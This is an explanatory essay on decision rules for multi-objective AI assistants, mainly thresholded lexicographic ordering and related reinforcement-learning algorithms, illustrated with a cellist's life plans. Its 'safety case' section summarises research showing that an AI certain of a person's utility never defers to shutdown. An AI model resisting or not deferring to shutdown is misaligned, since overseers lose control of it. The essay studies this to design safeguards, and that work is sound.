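The conflict remains even when some trade-offs are allowed. Lederman extends the result to people who accept certain exchanges, such as giving up one unit of either good to gain at least two of the other, but can't compare the options in other cases. He keeps Negative Dominance, gives up Independence, and shows that a theory of this kind is consistent.

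An assistant that applies the strict improvement rule to averages accepts the coin toss. But once the coin has landed, it faces a definite loss on one component, and if it applies the rule again, it must refuse to carry out the result. If it instead applies the rule to every possible outcome, it never tosses the coin. That is consistent, and it seems right for a decision someone makes once, such as giving up an instrument.

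The rule that no component may ever lose seems too strict for small, repeated decisions. A consumer who takes the coin toss once is sure to lose some of one fruit. After 20 tosses, the chance of having fewer apples or fewer oranges than at the start is about 12 percent, and after 100 it is below 0.1 percent.

### Allowing small losses

The simplest way to relax the rule is to set a tolerance, which is the number of points that any component may fall below the baseline. With a tolerance of t, a plan passes if

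Vᵢ(new plan) ≥ Vᵢ(baseline) − t for every component i

In the table of plans, the tolerance needed to admit a plan is the size of its largest loss. If the assistant chooses the highest weighted total among the plans that pass, the results are:

| Tolerance | Newly admitted plan | Assistant's choice | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 13% |
| 5 | D | D | 57% |
| 15 | B | B | 73% |
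| 20 | E | B | 73% |
| 50 | A | A | 100% |

Allowing a loss of at most 5 points makes more than half of the possible gain achievable, but the person would have to give up the cello to get the last quarter or so.

A tolerance can greatly reduce paralysis when there are many components. If each of 20 independent components has a 5 percent chance of falling by more than the tolerance, then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of changes pass, compared with one in a million under the strict rule. But getting the chance down to 5 percent can require a large tolerance. If the effects on each component follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the tolerance must be about 16 points, almost a third of the person's present cello score. A tolerance of 5 points would let through only about one change in 1,600. Small tolerances therefore help most when changes are small or affect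 few components.

Passing the test also doesn't make a change good, because a plan that lowers every component by 4 points passes with a tolerance of 5. The assistant still needs a weighted total or some other rule to choose among the plans that pass, and the tolerance only limits how many points the cello can lose under that rule.

That limit disappears if the baseline moves after every change. Ten changes that each take 5 points from the cello would bring it from 50 to 0 without any of them exceeding the tolerance. The assistant has to count losses from a fixed starting point, which makes the tolerance work like a floor.

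Moving the baseline causes the opposite problem under the strict rule. Once the person has adopted plan C, health may never fall below 55. Suppose they then get a job offer that would put health at 52, income at 70 and the rest at 50. The offer dominates the original baseline and has a higher total than plan C, 56.8 against 52.6, but the strict rule forbids it because health would fall by 3 points. If the offer had come first, the assistant could have accepted it.

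### Judging changes together

An assistant can also avoid paralysis without leaving any component worse off, by combining changes so that each one's gain outweighs the other's loss. For example, working extra shifts might raise the income score by 10 points and lower the cello score by 5, while a weekly lesson raises cello by 8 and lowers income by 3. The strict rule forbids either change alone but allows the two together, because they raise income by 7 points and cello by 3.

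Combining changes helps far more than searching for single ones. Suppose the assistant can scale each of n changes up or down, and their effects add up. Suppose also that every effect on every component is independent and as likely to be positive as negative. A standard count of the sign patterns in a random subspace then gives the chance that some combination improves all k components. It equals the chance of getting at most n − 1 heads in n + k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a single change, this is the chance of no heads in k tosses, or 2⁻ᵏ, as before. For 20 components, the chance of finding such a combination is about 3 percent with 10 changes, 50 percent with 20 and 92 percent with 30. An assistant that considers changes one at a time needs about 727,000 for an even chance.

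Real changes don't scale so smoothly. Nobody can take half a job, for example. The gains from a successful combination may also be tiny. But the calculation suggests that much of the paralysis comes from judging each step separately.

Bewley gives an example of why planning ahead matters. Someone borrows money against next year's income, which will be either low or high, and puts the chance of low income between 1/6 and 1/3. They may later be offered insurance that pays two units if income is low and costs one if it is high. Once they have the loan, the insurance lowers their expected utility if the chance of low income is 1/6 and raises it if the chance is 1/3, so under the inertia rule they decline. But if they had planned from the start to borrow slightly more and to insure if they could, their expected utility would have been higher for every probability in the range. Bewley concludes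 that it isn't rational to ignore the possible offer, however unlikely.

A combination protects the person only if all of it happens. If the extra shifts start in January and the teacher cancels the lessons in March, the cellist is left with the loss. The assistant can reduce this risk by making the protective change first, choosing steps the person can reverse, or applying a tolerance to the intermediate stages.

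### Asking the person

The person can also agree to a loss, so the strict improvement rule can instead determine when the assistant needs permission. The assistant may adopt plan C without asking but must ask about the other plans. However, if each change is equally likely to help or harm each of 20 components, independently of the others, the assistant would have to ask about almost every change. If it could accept losses up to a set limit without asking, and each component had a 5 percent chance of exceeding that limit, it would still have to ask about roughly 64 percent of changes.

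Paralysis can return when a question involves many attributes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) models a person who pays attention to each attribute of an option with some probability. In one version, the chance of choosing an option that is best on every attribute is the product of those probabilities. If each is 0.9, the person chooses the best option about 66 percent of the time with 4 attributes, but only 12 percent of the time with 20, and otherwise almost always stays with the default. The model is theoretical, and its outcome depends heavily on how it combines attention across attributes. In an example with three options and two attributes, the default gets 78 percent of the choices under the multiplicative rule and 25 percent under a rule that averages attention.

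An assistant can keep its questions short by leaving out components that barely change, as long as it clearly states every substantial loss. For plan B, it could ask whether the person would let their cello playing fall from 50 to 35 in return for gains of 20 points in health, 15 in income and 10 in friendship. If they say yes, the assistant can go ahead with a plan that the strict improvement rule would have forbidden.

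## Thresholded lexicographic ordering: priority up to a limit

A cellist who agrees to plan B accepts less playing but might still refuse to stop altogether. Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) can express that preference as a rule. It compares options one component at a time, in order of priority, and ignores gains in a component above its threshold. A minor component can therefore come first without deciding every choice, because options that meet its threshold are then compared on the next component.

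### The comparison rule

Tercan and Prabhu define the rule for options with K component scores, numbered from highest priority to lowest. Every component except the last has a threshold, τᵢ. To compare options u and v, lower any score above its threshold to the threshold itself, so that uᵢ becomes min(uᵢ, τᵢ), and leave the last score as it is. Then find the first position at which the clipped scores differ. The option with the higher score there ranks higher. In symbols, u ranks above v if there is a position i such that

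min(uⱼ, τⱼ) = min(vⱼ, τⱼ) for every j < i, and

min(uᵢ, τᵢ) > min(vᵢ, τᵢ) if i < K, or u_K > v_K if i = K

The options tie if all their clipped scores and their last scores are equal.

To apply this to the table of plans, put the cello first and the weighted sum of the other three components last, with weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 as before:

| | Cello | Cello clipped at 30 | Cello clipped at 60 | Sum of the other three |
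|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 30 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Plan A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69.5 |
| Plan B | 35 | 30 | 35 | 62.5 |
| Plan C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50.1 |
| Plan D | 45 | 30 | 45 | 58.9 |
| Plan E | 30 | 30 | 30 | 57.75 |

With a threshold of 30, every option except plan A reaches it. Those options tie on the cello, so the AI chooses plan B, which has the highest sum among them. With a threshold of 60, no option reaches it, so clipping changes nothing and the AI maximizes the cello. Plan C and the baseline tie at 50, and the AI chooses plan C because its sum is higher.

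The threshold doesn't have to be exact. Any threshold above 0 and up to 35 selects plan B, one above 35 and up to 45 selects plan D, and anything higher selects plan C. A threshold of 30 still selects plan B after the job offer improves plan A, whereas the cello's weight would have had to rise above 0.61 just to keep B ahead of A.

Above the threshold, though, the cello has no protection. The AI would let it fall from 50 to 30 if that raised the sum of the other components from 60 to 60.1. Using the full weighted total, including the cello, as the last component reduces this problem a little, because 20 points of cello then count for 1 point of the total. It also guarantees that a plan ranks above any plan it dominates.

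### Plain priority, thresholds and slack

*Lexicographic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms for plain lexicographic order, which has no thresholds. They maximize one reward, then maximize a second among the policies that maximize the first, and so on. A traveller who puts speed before scenery in this way takes the fastest route and considers scenery only if routes tie for fastest.

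In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) brought orders of this kind to reinforcement learning and used a minimum value for a component. They considered their approach most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and someone wants the one that is best by another criterion. A threshold creates more such cases, because every option that meets it counts as equally good. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller who needs to arrive within 30 minutes can choose the most scenic of the routes that are fast enough.

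Wray and colleagues introduced slack to these problems in *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). Slack is the amount by which a component may fall below its best attainable value. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, the traveller accepts a journey at most 20 percent slower than the fastest possible.

If the fastest route takes 25 minutes, both travellers accept up to 30. In heavy traffic, when the fastest route takes 40 minutes, the traveller with the 30-minute threshold must take it, while the one with 20 percent slack accepts up to 48. At night, when the fastest route takes 10 minutes, the first traveller still accepts up to 30, but the second accepts only up to 12.

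For the cello, a slack of 20 points gives the same result as a threshold of 30, because the best attainable score is 50. But suppose the assistant finds a plan F that devotes the year to music, with 60 for cello, 40 for health, 20 for income and 40 for friendship. The slack rule now requires a cello score of at least 40, so it selects plan D instead of plan B, although neither plan has changed and plan F isn't chosen. A fixed threshold of 30 still selects plan B.

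The opposite happens if, after an injury, no plan can raise the cello score above 20. A threshold of 30 then makes the AI preserve as much playing as possible, however much this harms the rest of the person's life, while a slack of 20 points lets the cello score fall to 0. A fixed threshold normally seems better for a minor component, because how much playing is enough shouldn't depend on how much the person could do by giving up other things. After an injury, the AI should ask the person whether the threshold still makes sense.

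### A ranking for every pair

TLO ranks any two options by the first clipped score on which they differ, and they tie if all their clipped scores are equal. This ranking is transitive, like alphabetical order, so any finite list of options has a best one or several that tie for best.

TLO avoids the paralysis of the strict improvement rule. With a cello threshold of 30, it selects plan B whether or not plan C is available.

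TLO avoids paralysis only if the thresholds are low enough to allow some worthwhile change. With a threshold of 60 and no plan C, the baseline has the highest cello score, so the AI changes nothing. It rejects plan D, which lowers the cello score by only 5 points, just as it would under the strict rule.

A complete ranking can also hide a hard choice. If the person can't compare plan A with plan B, an assistant that uses TLO still ranks B first. The assistant can't tell from the ranking that the person would find this choice difficult.

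### The safety case

The original argument for using several objectives in AI safety concerns much more serious conflicts than this one. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining what AI systems do, and found that all of them require decisions to account for several factors that may conflict. They showed that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but argued that maximizing a single expected utility supports such decisions poorly. They proposed combining a vector of utilities with a nonlinear rule for choosing actions, and TLO is one such rule.

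Safety applications usually put the most important component first. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) trained a simulated car on separate objectives, with safety ahead of traffic rules and comfort. If the car can't meet all its limits, it should meet the more important ones. Li and Czarnecki compare this to how people drive. The cello, though less important than health, comes first because it needs more protection, and the threshold limits this priority.

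*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a more formal case for strict priority. On an Archimedean scale, enough small gains add up to more than any given amount. With non-Archimedean preferences, such as a lexicographic order, one consideration can outrank another no matter how large the gain in the second. Benavoli and colleagues name utilitarianism, expected utility maximization and Bayesian reasoning as their main assumptions. In their model, the AI aims only to satisfy the person's preferences, which it learns from choices the person reports honestly.

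The first of their argument's three steps considers an AI that can carry out a new plan, keep the status quo or defer to the person, who may then accept the plan or switch the AI off. If the person sometimes chooses wrongly, deferring can be the AI's best option only if the AI is uncertain of the person's utility. Benavoli and colleagues first proved this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In the later paper they also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

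Suppose a fully rational person has two utilities and must always name a preferred option, even when the options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person combines the utilities with a weight that varies slightly around an average from one answer to the next. For example, if the cello's share of the total weight averages 15 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, the person prefers plan A to plan B about 75 percent of the time and B to A the rest of the time. To the AI, this looks like someone who makes mistakes, so an AI that is certain of their utility won't defer to them. If the person may answer "incomparable", deferring to a rational person is again never worse on every component than acting alone. Forced answers can therefore weaken a safety guarantee, although an AI that stays uncertain may still defer when answers are forced.

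In the non-Archimedean step, Benavoli and colleagues require that the AI never block a shutdown the person has ordered and never cause one the person hasn't. They also assume that there are finitely many options, that the preferences form a consistent and complete ranking, and that preferences about shutdown and about tasks don't depend on each other. The total utility is then the sum of a shutdown term and a task term, and the AI can meet both requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the person's current instruction.

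If a single task's value runs from 0 to 100, a bonus of 101 for obeying the instruction always outweighs it. With k tasks, the bonus has to exceed 100k, so no fixed finite bonus works for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the AI useless, because adding infinity to 10 or to 90 gives the same result, and the AI could no longer tell a good task outcome from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic order that puts obedience first and the value of the tasks second.

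The proof concerns a clear yes-or-no command, and strict priority is necessary in it only if the number of tasks is unlimited, so it doesn't show that minor preferences need strict priority. In the table of plans, where scores stop at 100, it is enough to use the earlier formula, which subtracts 100 from the total if the cello score is below 30. TLO also lacks the incomparability that the second step calls for, though Benavoli and colleagues note that incomplete preferences can be combined with lexicographic orders.

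### One point below the threshold

When the cello comes first in the ordering and its score is below the threshold, TLO puts any improvement in that score ahead of any gain in the other objectives. Suppose the threshold is 30. Plan G scores 95 for health, 90 for income, 90 for friendship and 29 for cello, while plan H scores 5 on each of the first three and 30 for cello. TLO ranks plan H above plan G, though hardly any cellist would.

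Lowering the threshold to 20 fixes this example, but the same problem then occurs at 19. A better fix is to put thresholds on the major components ahead of the cello, for example 40 each for health, income and friendship. Plan H then loses to plan G. But a plan with exactly 40, 40, 40 and 30 would still beat plan G, so one point of cello can still outweigh 155 points elsewhere.

Using thresholds also requires choosing their order, and ten components can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Few people could say whether friendship comes before health in their lives, let alone rank ten values. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the order doesn't affect the best policy if all the thresholds can be met at once. Plans B and E both meet thresholds of 60 for health, 55 for income, 55 for friendship and 30 for cello, so every order of these four leaves a choice between B and E, and plan B wins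 if the weighted total comes last.

The order becomes decisive when the thresholds conflict. With thresholds of 75 for health, 60 for income and 30 for cello, no plan meets all three:

| Order of priority | Choice |
|---|---|
| Health, income, cello | A |
| Income, health, cello | A |
| Health, cello, income | D |
| Cello, health, income | D |
| Income, cello, health | B |
| Cello, income, health | B |

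In each case, the AI misses the threshold for the component ranked third. Putting safety first in a self-driving car is easy to defend, but this person may have no firm view on which of the three thresholds to give up. An assistant could check whether different orders lead to different plans and ask the person only when they do.

### Small differences and uncertain estimates

Below the threshold, a difference of 0.1 points in the estimated cello score determines the choice, even if the estimate could be wrong by 2 points. The AI might therefore give up a large and certain gain in health because of an error in that estimate. Li and Czarnecki replaced fixed thresholds with slack partly because the values their system learned were so inaccurate.

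Treating small differences as ties seems an obvious solution, but it can make preferences run in a circle. Suppose differences of up to 2 points of cello count as ties, and three plans have these scores, all below the cello's threshold of 30:

| | Cello | Sum of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 20 | 60 |
| Plan Q | 21.5 | 50 |
| Plan R | 23 | 40 |

P beats Q because they tie on the cello and P has the higher sum. Q beats R for the same reason. But R beats P, because a difference of 3 points of cello is too large to ignore. Slack avoids the circle by measuring every plan against the highest cello score available. With a slack of 2, only Q and R qualify, and Q wins. But the choice can again depend on plans that nobody picks.

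Clipping also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain, whether the AI clips before or after averaging. Tercan and Prabhu clip the expected value of each component, so the earlier gamble, an even chance of 70 or 0 for cello, passes a threshold of 30. If the AI instead clips each outcome before averaging, the gamble scores only 15 and fails. But then a small risk can decide the choice. If plan B carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that ends the cello playing, its clipped average is 29.97, so it loses to plan D, which has no such risk and scores 30. Plan D wins even though its other components total 3.6 points less, and it would win however large that gap was.

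Benavoli and colleagues describe the same problem with a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so an AI that put this rule above everything might refuse to drive to get coffee. They consider the shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning and consequences are relatively clear. The effects of a new job on someone's music are much less predictable.

A threshold on the probability of a good outcome can prevent this extreme caution. Suppose the first component is the chance that the cello score stays at 30 or above, with a threshold of 95 percent. Plan B passes at 99.9 percent despite the risk of injury, while the even gamble fails at 50 percent. The AI no longer has to avoid every small risk, although a tiny difference in probability can still decide the choice near 95 percent.

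### Values the person would trade

TLO may also misdescribe what the person wants. If the cellist would give up one point of cello for 60 points of health when cello is at 30, cello doesn't have strict priority for them. Most people probably make trades like this, even with things they care about deeply.

One reply is that the order can serve as a standing instruction to an assistant that doesn't know the person's values well, even if it doesn't describe those values exactly. Someone might similarly tell a financial adviser never to sell the family home without asking. The person can still make exceptions, but only if the assistant brings such cases to them, and TLO on its own gives it no reason to do so.

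A steep but finite penalty can come closer to the person's values. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the other three components minus 5 points for every point by which the cello falls short of 30. The other three components can't add up to more than 95, so a plan that ends the cello playing, which loses 150 points, can never beat a plan that meets the threshold. Plan G misses the threshold by one point, so its score drops from 87.5 to 82.5, still above plan H's 4.75. Plan B still beats plan A.

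This rule protects almost as well against losing the cello entirely, without letting one point override everything else. But someone has to decide that each point of cello below 30 counts as much as 5 points of the weighted sum. TLO's main advantage, when the components have no common scale, is that it doesn't need this exchange rate. When the person can give even a rough rate, the penalty seems better because it allows a small shortfall in return for a very large gain.

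## Learning a policy under a thresholded order

With the table of plans, the assistant only has to compare finished plans. A learning agent usually has no such list, so it has to build a policy from many small decisions, such as whether to accept this week's extra shift, and learn from experience how each one affects every component. TLO is much harder to apply to these decisions than to whole plans.

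### Thresholded Q-learning

Many attempts start from Q-learning, a standard method for a single reward. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The estimate is the discounted total reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a little toward

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

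where r is the reward it has just received and s′ is the new state. The true values satisfy this relation on average, which is called the Bellman optimality equation. With enough experience, the estimates approach the true values, and the agent can simply take the action with the highest estimate.

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which goes back to Gábor and colleagues' 1998 paper, keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ for each component. To choose an action, the agent goes through the components in order of priority and shortens its list of acceptable actions:

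```
acceptable = all actions in this state
for each component i except the last, in order of priority:
    best = highest min(Q_i, threshold_i) among the acceptable actions
    keep only the acceptable actions that reach best
take the remaining action with the highest Q for the last component
```

While it learns, the agent also takes a random action now and then, so that it tries everything.

Suppose the cello comes first with a threshold of 30, and the agent has three ways to spend the week. It estimates their cello scores as 10, 32 and 45, and the sums of their other components as 66, 61 and 52. Cello scores above 30 count as 30, so the second and third options tie on cello and both beat the first. The agent then chooses the second option because its other components have a higher sum than the third's.

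The updates follow the same order. Each component's estimate assumes that the agent will later choose the best action for that component among those acceptable under the components ahead of it.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

Suppose the cellist's quartet rehearses 40 times in a season. The cellist is willing to miss up to 10 rehearsals, and each missed rehearsal frees an evening for paid work. The first component is −1 for each absence, with a threshold of −10. The second component is income, and neither component is discounted. Under the best policy, the cellist misses exactly 10 rehearsals.

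Gábor and colleagues' method stores the clipped values and uses them in later updates. At the last rehearsal, attending is worth 0 and missing is worth −1. Clipping lowers both to −10, so both are acceptable. At the rehearsal before that, attending is worth 0 − 10 = −10 and missing is worth −1 − 10 = −11, so the agent has to attend. The same holds for every earlier rehearsal, so the agent misses only the last one.

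Li and Czarnecki store unclipped values instead and accept any action whose value is within a fixed slack of the best action's value. Attending tonight's rehearsal is then worth 0 and missing it is worth −1, because the estimates assume perfect attendance afterwards. A slack of 1 or more makes missing acceptable every time, so the agent misses all 40 rehearsals. With a smaller slack it misses none, so no value of the slack produces 10 absences.

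A thresholded order creates two problems that don't arise with a single reward. First, the best way to continue from a state depends on what the agent has already received. For example, whether the cellist can miss tonight's rehearsal depends on earlier absences, which the state doesn't record. Second, the agent estimates future attendance as if it will maximize attendance from now on, but it will settle for any acceptable action.

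Li and Czarnecki warn that the clipped method can produce "arbitrarily bad" policies, even when another policy would meet the threshold everywhere. They add that learning from samples introduces a bias, because the agent clips each sampled outcome before averaging. A threshold that the designer meant for the average then works more like a threshold on each outcome, as in the earlier cello gamble.

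Even a small error in estimating values can make a safe action look unsafe. For example, if a safety component scores −1 for a crash, with a threshold of −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, underestimating the next state's value by more than about 0.005 is enough under Li and Czarnecki's formula.

### Successes and failures by type of task

Tercan and Prabhu sort the known results by when a component pays its reward and whether it pushes the agent to finish the task:

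| Protected component | Other component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only at the end | Pushes the agent to finish | Worked in Deep Sea Treasure |
| Pays only at the end, with no push to finish | Various driving goals | Worked in Li and Czarnecki's simulated car |
| Pays along the way | Various | Failed in tests by Vamplew and colleagues |
| Pays only at the end and pushes the agent to finish | No push to finish | Failed in Tercan and Prabhu's maze |

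The successes are individual case studies and don't guarantee success on similar tasks.

In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues found in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning clearly beat weighted sums when most of the good options lay on concave parts of the Pareto front. No weights select such options, which include the balanced (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier example. But weighted sums did better when rewards also arrived before the end of an episode, because thresholded Q-learning ignores rewards the agent has already received.

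This failure matters a great deal for a minor component, since much of what people value in playing an instrument comes throughout the process, not only at the end. Suppose the cello component earns 1 point for every rehearsal attended, with a threshold of 30, and the paid work is available only during the last 10 rehearsals. By then the cellist has attended 30 rehearsals, which meets the threshold, so they could take the work. But the agent counts only future rehearsals, and the remaining 10 can't earn 30 points, so it chooses to attend them all and gives up the work. The same method can therefore protect the cello far too much and sacrifice the person's other preferences.

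Tercan and Prabhu's maze shows the other failure. The direct route from the start to the goal takes two steps and crosses a penalty square, while a four-step detour avoids it. The agent's first priority is to reach the goal and its second is to avoid the penalty, so it should take the detour.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 90 and the detour 72.9. If the threshold is 100, only the final step into the goal reaches it. Everywhere else the agent chooses by the first component alone, so it takes the quickest route, across the penalty square. A threshold of 72.9 allows the detour. But beside the goal, entering it is worth 100 and bumping into the wall is worth 90, because the agent could still enter on the next step. Both values meet the threshold and neither action incurs a penalty, so the agent may stay there indefinitely.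 Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal within reach is worth 100, so the agent never has to enter the goal.

Slack doesn't solve this. The agent needs a slack of at least 17.1 to take the detour and less than 10 to be sure of entering the goal. Tercan and Prabhu show that both requirements can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to 1.

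For example, the protected component might be giving one concert, while the other component counts lost evenings with friends. With discounting, the assistant rushes toward the concert and gives up every evening that would delay it. Without discounting, skipping practice is always acceptable because the concert is still possible next week, so the concert may never happen. A fixed date would help with endless postponement if the state included the time left, because skipping practice would eventually make the concert impossible.

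Tercan and Prabhu describe another problem, in a longer maze with four rows of penalty squares. The penalty is 5 points for each of the first and last rows and 4 for each of the middle two, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A reasonable compromise is to avoid only the two worst rows. But the value of reaching the goal rises as the agent gets closer, so a threshold low enough to allow the first detour allows all the others. A slack large enough for the last detour also allows the earlier ones. Similarly, an assistant with one fixed threshold may be unable to limit its concessions to the weeks when they would help most.

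### Adding a memory

Tercan and Prabhu's most direct remedy is to record past rewards in the state. In their example, a driver crosses the country, and an employer reimburses tolls up to a set budget. The state consists of the current city and the money left in the budget. On arrival, the reward is the pleasure of the destination if the driver has stayed within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspending. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward ranks complete journeys the same way as the thresholded order, so ordinary Q-learning and its convergence proofs apply.

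An assistant that counted absences could then stop at exactly 10. But tracking a count from 0 to 40 multiplies the number of states by 41, and tracking three such counts multiplies it by nearly 69,000. Exploration also becomes harder. Until the agent learns to stay within budget, every episode ends with a penalty, so the agent may avoid finishing. And when outcomes depend on chance, an agent that maximizes the average of this reward may accept a small risk of exceeding the budget in exchange for enough pleasure, as with the steep but finite penalty discussed earlier.

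If the assistant has a complete model of how actions change the state, it can use Wray and colleagues' slack-based value iteration. This method calculates the first component's best value in every state and keeps the actions whose values are within a set slack of that best value. It then does the same for the next component, using only the remaining actions.

Slack accumulates over successive decisions. Li and Czarnecki's bound on the total shortfall is the slack per decision divided by (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 times the slack, so guaranteeing a total loss of at most 20 points of cello means rejecting any decision that loses more than 0.2 points. Tercan and Prabhu consider such slacks generally too tight to express what a user wants. They add that Pineda and colleagues found the algorithm can still be useful without this limit on slack, although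 the guarantee is lost.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) combines layers of this kind with a memory of the largest single cost so far along a route. The state has to include this cost because the first objective is to keep the largest cost as low as possible. Similarly, a cellist might care more about the longest gap in their playing than about the yearly total.

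### Projecting gradients onto cones

Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman problem by adjusting the policy's parameters directly, without first learning the value of the best possible behaviour. The agent tries its current policy, estimates the gradient of each component and takes a small step in a direction that improves the results. Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm chooses that direction as follows:

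1. Find the first component below its threshold. If every threshold is met, take the last component.
2. Start with that component's gradient.
3. For each component ahead of it in the order, check whether the direction is safe for that component. If not, replace it with the nearest safe direction.
4. If the final direction is safe for all of those components, take a step. Otherwise, stop.

A direction counts as safe for a component if its angle to that component's gradient is at most 90° − Δ, where Δ is the conservativeness angle. These directions form a cone around the gradient. When Δ is 0, the cone covers the half of space in which the component doesn't get worse, at least for infinitely small steps. Real steps are larger, so a step along the edge of this cone can still make the component worse, just as someone who takes a straight step along the contour of a round hilltop ends up slightly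 lower. A positive Δ avoids this by pointing each step a little uphill.

For example, suppose the cello has met its threshold and the agent now wants to raise income. The cello's gradient is a = (1, 0), and income's gradient is g = (−0.5, 0.866), which also has length 1 and lies at φ = 120° to a. Following g directly would lower cello at a rate of 0.5. Tercan and Prabhu's formula for the nearest safe direction is

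(cos Δ / sin φ) × sin(Δ + φ) × [g + a × (‖g‖/‖a‖) × (sin φ × tan Δ − cos φ)]

where ‖g‖ and ‖a‖ are the lengths of the two gradients. The results for two angles are:

| Rule | Direction | Rate of change in cello | Rate of change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income's own gradient | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Projection with Δ = 0° | (0, 0.866) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Projection with Δ = 10° | (0.133, 0.754) | 0.13 | 0.59 |

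The wider safety margin slows the improvement in income. If the gradients are more than 170° apart, a Δ of 10° leaves no safe direction, and the algorithm stops.

In its plain form, the projection can leave the agent stuck because it protects a component's current level rather than its threshold. If the cello is at 50 when training starts and the threshold is 30, the agent may not take a step that lowers it, so it can't move toward plan B. Tercan and Prabhu therefore offer a variant that ignores components well above their thresholds. In a small test with two mathematical functions, the protected one had a threshold of −0.5. The plain version left it at −0.450, while the variant let it fall to −0.496 and raised the other function from −0.580 to −0.554. The variant's path zigzagged because it sometimes lowered the protected function too far and then had to raise it again.

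Tercan and Prabhu prove that, for smooth, concave functions and small enough steps, the algorithm raises the component it is improving without lowering the components ahead of it, until it can't find a safe improvement. Neural networks generally don't satisfy these assumptions, and the agent has to estimate its gradients from noisy experience.

Tercan and Prabhu tested the algorithm on the two types of task where thresholded Q-learning fails. In a maze where the protected component collected penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90 percent of 100 trials. In a maze where the agent had to reach the goal first and avoid penalties second, 4 of 10 runs did. These results are better than complete failure, but a designer who trained only one policy would run a substantial risk of getting one that doesn't work. The designer could instead train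 several and test them before use, provided the tests can detect the loss of a minor component.

The third test was a binary tree with 32 fruits at its ends, each with random amounts of six nutrients. The agent turned left or right five times to reach a fruit, and had to find the one that best matched the thresholds. The algorithm succeeded with a suitable Δ and failed with a Δ of 0, and thresholded Q-learning also failed. Even with only 32 possible outcomes, the result depended on Δ, an angle that no user could derive from their values.

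### Algorithms that provably converge

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for strict lexicographic order, which has no thresholds. Strict order avoids the rehearsal problem because the agent keeps only the actions that are best for the first component. Choosing among those actions to help the second component doesn't change the first component's value, so the first component's Bellman equation still holds.

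Their value-based algorithm works much like the pseudocode above, but it treats actions as tied if their values differ by less than a small tolerance. It converges to the correct policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and a few standard conditions hold. The tolerance must also be smaller than any real difference between two actions' values, a limit that Skalse and colleagues admit designers generally can't know in advance. For larger tolerances, they guarantee that each of the first two components eventually falls short by at most the tolerance divided by (1 − γ), but this guarantee doesn't cover the cello, which is in fourth place.

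The policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues improves the first component, and improves each later one on the condition that those before it don't fall by more than a small tolerance. Each condition has a multiplier that rises while the policy violates the condition, which gives the protected component more influence. The algorithm makes all the adjustments at once, but at different speeds. At any moment, it is effectively maximizing a weighted sum of the components, with weights that change during training. They prove that the algorithm inherits the convergence guarantees of the underlying single-reward method, though these may ensure only that no small change to the final policy would improve it.

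They tested learning speed on random problems with 256 or 512 states and up to 16 rewards. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, which is encouraging for anyone working with ten components. They also compared their algorithms, with safety ranked above performance, to three constrained-learning methods in three environments. In a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent had a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction at each step, their value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the three constrained-learning methods.

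In the third environment, a busy road intersection, no algorithm did much better than random driving at avoiding collisions. But the algorithms still learned to reach the destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. If someone put the cello first, an assistant that couldn't learn to protect it would still carry on raising the other components.

Tercan and Prabhu object that strict order doesn't let a user treat every value above a threshold as equally good. A designer could work around this by recording the year's cello total in the state and giving a first reward of 1 at the end of the year if the total is at least 30. The convergence proof would then apply, but the agent would be maximizing the probability of reaching 30, so even a tiny risk to the cello would again outweigh everything else. Skalse and colleagues note that their algorithms guarantee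 a safe policy only at the end of training, so an agent that learned by experimenting on someone's actual year could lose the cello before training ended.

### A series of constrained problems

Tercan and Prabhu also break the task into constrained decision processes, in which the agent maximizes one reward subject to minimum levels for others. If some policy meets every threshold, the order doesn't matter and solving one such problem is enough. Otherwise, the agent checks whether any policy meets the first threshold in the order, then whether any meets the first two, and so on until none does. It then maximizes the component whose threshold it couldn't meet, while still meeting the thresholds before it.

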